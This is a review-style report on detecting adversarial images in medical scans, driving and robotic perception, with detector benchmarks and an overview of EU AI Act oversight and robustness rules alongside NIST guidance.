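Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and judged that only nine dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their count may be somewhat low, since it includes none from 2021, the year of Folke and colleagues' experiment. Even so, very little research examines how people respond to attacks compared with how machines do.

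### How a review queue would differ

The experiments contained far more altered inputs than a reviewer would normally see. Four fifths of the bird photographs and half of the mammograms were altered. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026) tested 24 experienced researchers using 104 images, half of which were fake. In the queue described earlier, fewer than one case in a thousand was adversarial. Reviewers who rarely see an attack may stop looking for one, and experiments with so many altered images can't measure that effect.

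A detector would also change which attacks reviewers see. If it mostly catches the more visible alterations, reviewers may do better than these experiments suggest. But it can also reject a picture because of patterns that people can't see.

In most of these tests, people saw only the picture. The background records in a case file could help a reviewer more than eyesight, especially when an attacker has convincingly changed the image's content. But a reviewer also has to decide the case as well as judge whether the image is genuine, and the mammogram readers didn't have to make a diagnosis.

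Researchers could test reviewers directly by hiding a few altered inputs in a working queue and measuring the reviewers' final decisions, including how often they wrongly doubted clean cases. Some reviewers would see the detector's reason and an explanation, while others would see only the input. A fair test of saliency maps would have to include some attacks that also target the maps.

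## What do medicine, driving and the law require of detection and review?

Human review helps only if the decision can wait. Most medical scans can wait for a second reading, but a moving car needs an automatic fallback when it rejects a road sign. EU law will require many high-risk systems to have some protection against adversarial inputs and some human oversight. Neither the law nor the main US guidance sets a required detection rate.

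### Medical imaging

In cancer imaging, a missed attack can leave a tumour untreated or send a healthy patient for treatment. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) write in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* that the motive may be fraud, such as false referrals or unnecessary prescriptions.

The effect of a false rejection depends on how the hospital uses the system. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a false rejection only removes the automatic second opinion. If the system reads scans alone to save money, each false rejection takes up some of the radiologist time the system was supposed to save. Most cancer scans can wait for hours or days, so a person can usually review a rejected one in time, but a scan for a suspected stroke can't wait that long.

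#### Five detectors for cancer scans

Joel and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recognise cancer in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. On clean images, the classifiers were right 75.4%, 76.4% and 92.4% of the time. Projected gradient descent attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.004, about one brightness level in an 8-bit image, reduced their accuracy to 25.6%, 23.9% and 7.7%.

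The researchers then compared five detectors. Two were neural networks, ResNet and DenseNet, that examined the image directly. The other three were simpler models that used features from a DenseNet. The researchers trained all five on clean images and on images altered by one multi-step attack, then tested them on that attack and two closely related ones. Each test set had as many attacked images as clean ones, so guessing would score 50%.

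| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI | Lowest score in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% | 69.8% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% | 67.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% | 58.8% |

The first three columns show accuracy against projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.004, and the last covers all three attacks at budgets of 0.004 and 0.008. Each figure reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, so none is a detection rate.

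In the MRI tests, at a budget of 0.008, the support vector machine scored the same 84.1% against each of the three attacks. It most likely caught every attacked image and made all its mistakes on the clean ones, which were the same in each test. If so, its false-positive rate was about 32%.

Joel and colleagues also measured how much the ResNet detector improved the diagnoses. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, it raised accuracy from 50.6% to 75.6% for CT scans and from 50.2% to 76.4% for mammograms, about the same as on clean images alone. For MRI scans it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 74.1%, while adversarial training reached 87.9%. But the detector's accuracy figures exclude the attacked scans it correctly rejects. In a hospital, those patients would still need a diagnosis, so someone would have to read or repeat their scans.

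#### A noise test from 2026

A newer detector adds random noise to a scan and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that a little noise disrupts the fine pattern of an attack but leaves the anatomy readable. The system rejects a scan if the classifier's output changes by more than

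θ = 2 · std(t)

where t is the list of changes that the same noise causes in clean images, and std is their standard deviation. If these changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 5% of clean images exceed the threshold.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.10. A clean X-ray whose probability of pneumonia moves from 0.97 to 0.94 passes, because the change is only 0.03. An attacked X-ray whose probability moves from 0.05 to 0.80 fails, and the 0.80 suggests that the original scan showed pneumonia.

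In tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, with three classifiers and four attacks, the method caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and rejected an average of 3.0% of clean ones. The detection rate ranged from 81.7%, for a one-step attack on retinal photographs, to 99.8%, for an attack on brain scans. These results are for the noise level that worked best, so they may slightly overstate the method's performance.

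At a false-positive rate of 3%, a hospital that processes 1,000 clean scans a day would have to review about 30 of them. That seems manageable if the detection rate doesn't drop.

#### Why high scores don't settle clinical safety

Both studies used fixed attacks that targeted only the classifier. The noise test is similar to feature squeezing and probably has the same weakness, because an attacker can look for a change that survives the noise. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes one such technique, expectation over transformation, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The technique produces adversarial inputs that still work after changes such as a new camera angle. An attacker could use random noise instead of camera angles.

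The ResNet and DenseNet detectors are separate neural networks trained on attacks. Carlini and Wagner found this type of detector least effective against an attacker who knows about it. Joel and colleagues found that larger changes, which do the most damage, are also the easiest to detect, which they find somewhat reassuring. But the attacks they tested weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a large change that it fails to detect.

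High scores can also depend on where an attack changes the image. *LatAtk*, a 2025 study of attacks on medical images, reports that researchers attributed the easy detection of earlier attacks to extensive changes outside the diseased area. Similarly, a detector worked on the handwritten digits because the attacks had altered the blank border. The attack in *LatAtk* concentrates its changes on the diseased area.

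Other attacks generate altered X-rays with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, instead of adding noise to an existing scan. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) tests these attacks and finds that adversarial training helped more than simple preprocessing. But even when 75% of the training was adversarial, the classifier didn't regain its accuracy on clean images, and the generated X-rays remained the hardest to defend against. The study recommends that evaluators add such attacks to the usual tests.

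Keeping a hospital's model secret may not help much either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, created a single faint pattern that disrupts models that analyse microscope images of tissue. They built it using one model, but it also reduced the accuracy of six others. On one collection of images, the accuracy of a further model of a different design fell from 92.8% to 46.9%. Wang and colleagues warn that such an attack could make a malignant tumour look benign to the model, and that the danger is greatest where no human expert checks the result.

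Joel and colleagues conclude that clinicians should closely supervise these systems. Supervision protects better against added noise than against realistic changes to the anatomy, which the specialists in the mammogram study often missed.

### Driving and robotics

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If its camera can first read a speed-limit sign from 50 metres away, it has less than four seconds before it passes the sign. During a two-minute review, it would travel 1.7 kilometres.

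A missed attack could make the car speed up where it should slow down, or ignore a stop sign. A false rejection can be dangerous too, because the car may brake when drivers behind don't expect it. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 1,800 a minute, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 18 false alarms a minute. The system could wait for several suspicious pictures in a row before reacting, but this would use up some of the few seconds available.

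#### What the car can do instead

Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), describe a rejection as a reason to switch to a "verified safety path", meaning a fallback whose safety someone has already checked. They don't design one, but there are several possibilities:

| Fallback | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
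| Use a stored speed limit | An up-to-date map | Roadworks may have changed the limit |
| Use another sensor | A sensor that can provide the same information | Radar can detect an obstacle but can't read a sign |
| Slow down | A few seconds and enough space | Traffic behind may be too close |
| Stop | A safe place to stop | A stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard |
| Call remote staff | A connection and a car that is already safe | The answer comes after the car has passed the sign |

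A person can therefore help the car get moving again after it has stopped, but can't decide what the sign says in time. An attacker could also use the fallback to block a road by altering a sign so that passing cars reject it and stop. This is a physical version of the under-confidence attack.

Scholz and colleagues mainly wanted to catch the classifier's confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold does not reject. They trained a second network, the monitor, to predict which images would give the classifier a high loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If the answer is wrong, p is below one half, so the loss is above 0.693. If the cut-off for a high loss is set below 0.693, the monitor is trained to reject every wrong answer, however confident the classifier was.

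The researchers tested the monitor on German traffic signs and pictures of clothing. With a cut-off of 0.1, the clothing monitor reduced the error rate from 12.0% to 3.3% on the images the system still answered, but it rejected 37% of all images. A car that rejected road signs at that rate would often depend on its fallback. The researchers didn't test the monitor against attacks.

#### A robotic vision study from March 2026

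Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, set out to detect attacks on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as, for example, "road" or "pedestrian" so that a robot or car can locate what is around it. Their clearest results show how much damage an attack does rather than how often a detector catches it.

They measured the damage using mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the area that both labelled images assign to the class by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. It then averages these scores over all classes. If each image marks 100 pixels as "pedestrian" and 50 of these overlap, the score for that class is 50/150, or 0.33.

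Under a one-step attack, the mIoU fell from 1.00 to 0.48 at a budget of 0.02 and to 0.10 at a budget of 0.10. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell less, from 100% to 78% and 49% at the same budgets, and some classes disappeared. The perfect score without an attack suggests that Sharawy and colleagues compared the results with the model's own output on the clean image, since segmentation models are hardly ever perfect. The scores would then measure how much the attack changed the output, whether or not the original output was correct.

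The evidence for the detector is much weaker. The researchers made it by keeping two of the 102 outputs of a larger classifier. Its two versions had validation accuracies of about 70% in most of the first ten rounds of training, with one as low as 30%. The paper doesn't report a detection rate, a false-positive rate or an adaptive test, so its claim that the detector makes segmentation more robust has little support. It also doesn't test what a robot should do after a rejection.

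### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has special rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and some systems in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

#### Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several named kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

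The article sets no minimum number of attacks a system must catch, no list of attacks a provider must test, and no limit on how many clean inputs a system may reject. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to state a bypass rate. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans may help make a system robust, and these plans could include the fallback a car needs after it rejects an input.

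Technical standards may eventually make these duties more specific. The Act instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) was written to inform such standards. In July 2026, EU lawmakers were still citing delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the rules. Scholz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no suitable standard existed for assessing the safety of neural networks in cars.

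#### Article 14: human oversight

Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
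- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse it; and
- stop the system in a safe state.

A review queue could meet several of these requirements, but the article doesn't limit how many cases one person may handle or set a minimum time for each. It would still be hard to call oversight "effective" if a tired reviewer approved hundreds of cases a day without looking closely.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

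*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies providing a system and the organisations using it. A provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but awareness alone may not stop them from relying on a wrong answer. The organisation using the system controls other important factors, such as deadlines and workload.

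#### When the rules apply, and to what

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. It also changed which products they cover directly:

| System | Status of Articles 14 and 15 |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as employment, credit and law enforcement | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
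| Machinery, including industrial robots | Don't apply directly; corresponding rules must apply under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Don't apply directly; vehicle law is to include corresponding requirements "in due course" |

The duties for medical devices could still narrow. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit parts of the Act because a product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection.

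High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are also generally exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. The company can keep selling new units of the same model under this exemption. A medical classifier first sold in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without having to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

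A second way to show compliance is to meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The law then treats the product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too, as far as the manufacturer's official declaration covers the Article 15 requirements.

### What NIST says about detection

NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy casts more doubt on detectors than the AI Act does. NIST concludes that detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as designing other defences against them, citing the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke and Tramèr's theorem. It leaves out the theorem's two qualifications, the halved budget and the impractical computing time.

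NIST recommends testing new defences with adaptive attacks, but it doesn't set a detection rate either. It names three approaches that have held up better than the rest, and detection isn't one of them. One is adversarial training, and the other two can provide proofs:

- **Randomized smoothing** classifies an input under random noise and returns the most likely answer. This can give a proof that no change within a certain L2 distance would alter the answer.
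- **Formal verification** uses mathematical methods to prove that a network is robust, but it is difficult to apply to large networks.

Randomized smoothing and the noise test for medical scans both add random noise, but only randomized smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. NIST says all three approaches trade off robustness against accuracy and require extra computation. It considers designing accurate models that resist these attacks an open problem.

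### Detection and review in real use

The medical, traffic-sign and robotics detectors in these studies are proposals that researchers tested on stored images. NIST describes two commercial systems that have faced real attackers, and one of them clearly includes human review.

The first is ID.me, a service that checks people's identity using their faces. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies, many of which were paying unemployment benefits. People used masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of someone else. The figure excludes any attempts that ID.me missed. According to US prosecutors, a man who wore various wigs got fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

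The second is a commercial detector of phishing websites that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 of these cases and identified 100 as adversarial, or about one in 46. If each case took two minutes, analysts would spend about an hour and a half for each adversarial page, far less than in the earlier example of a million inputs a day, where attacks were much rarer.

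The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating the best possible change, so a reject option can catch some real attacks even if it would fail against an expert who had studied it. But the researchers looked only at pages the system had already marked as uncertain. The 100 cases therefore exclude any attack that made the system confidently accept a phishing page, and we can't tell from them how many attacks got through.
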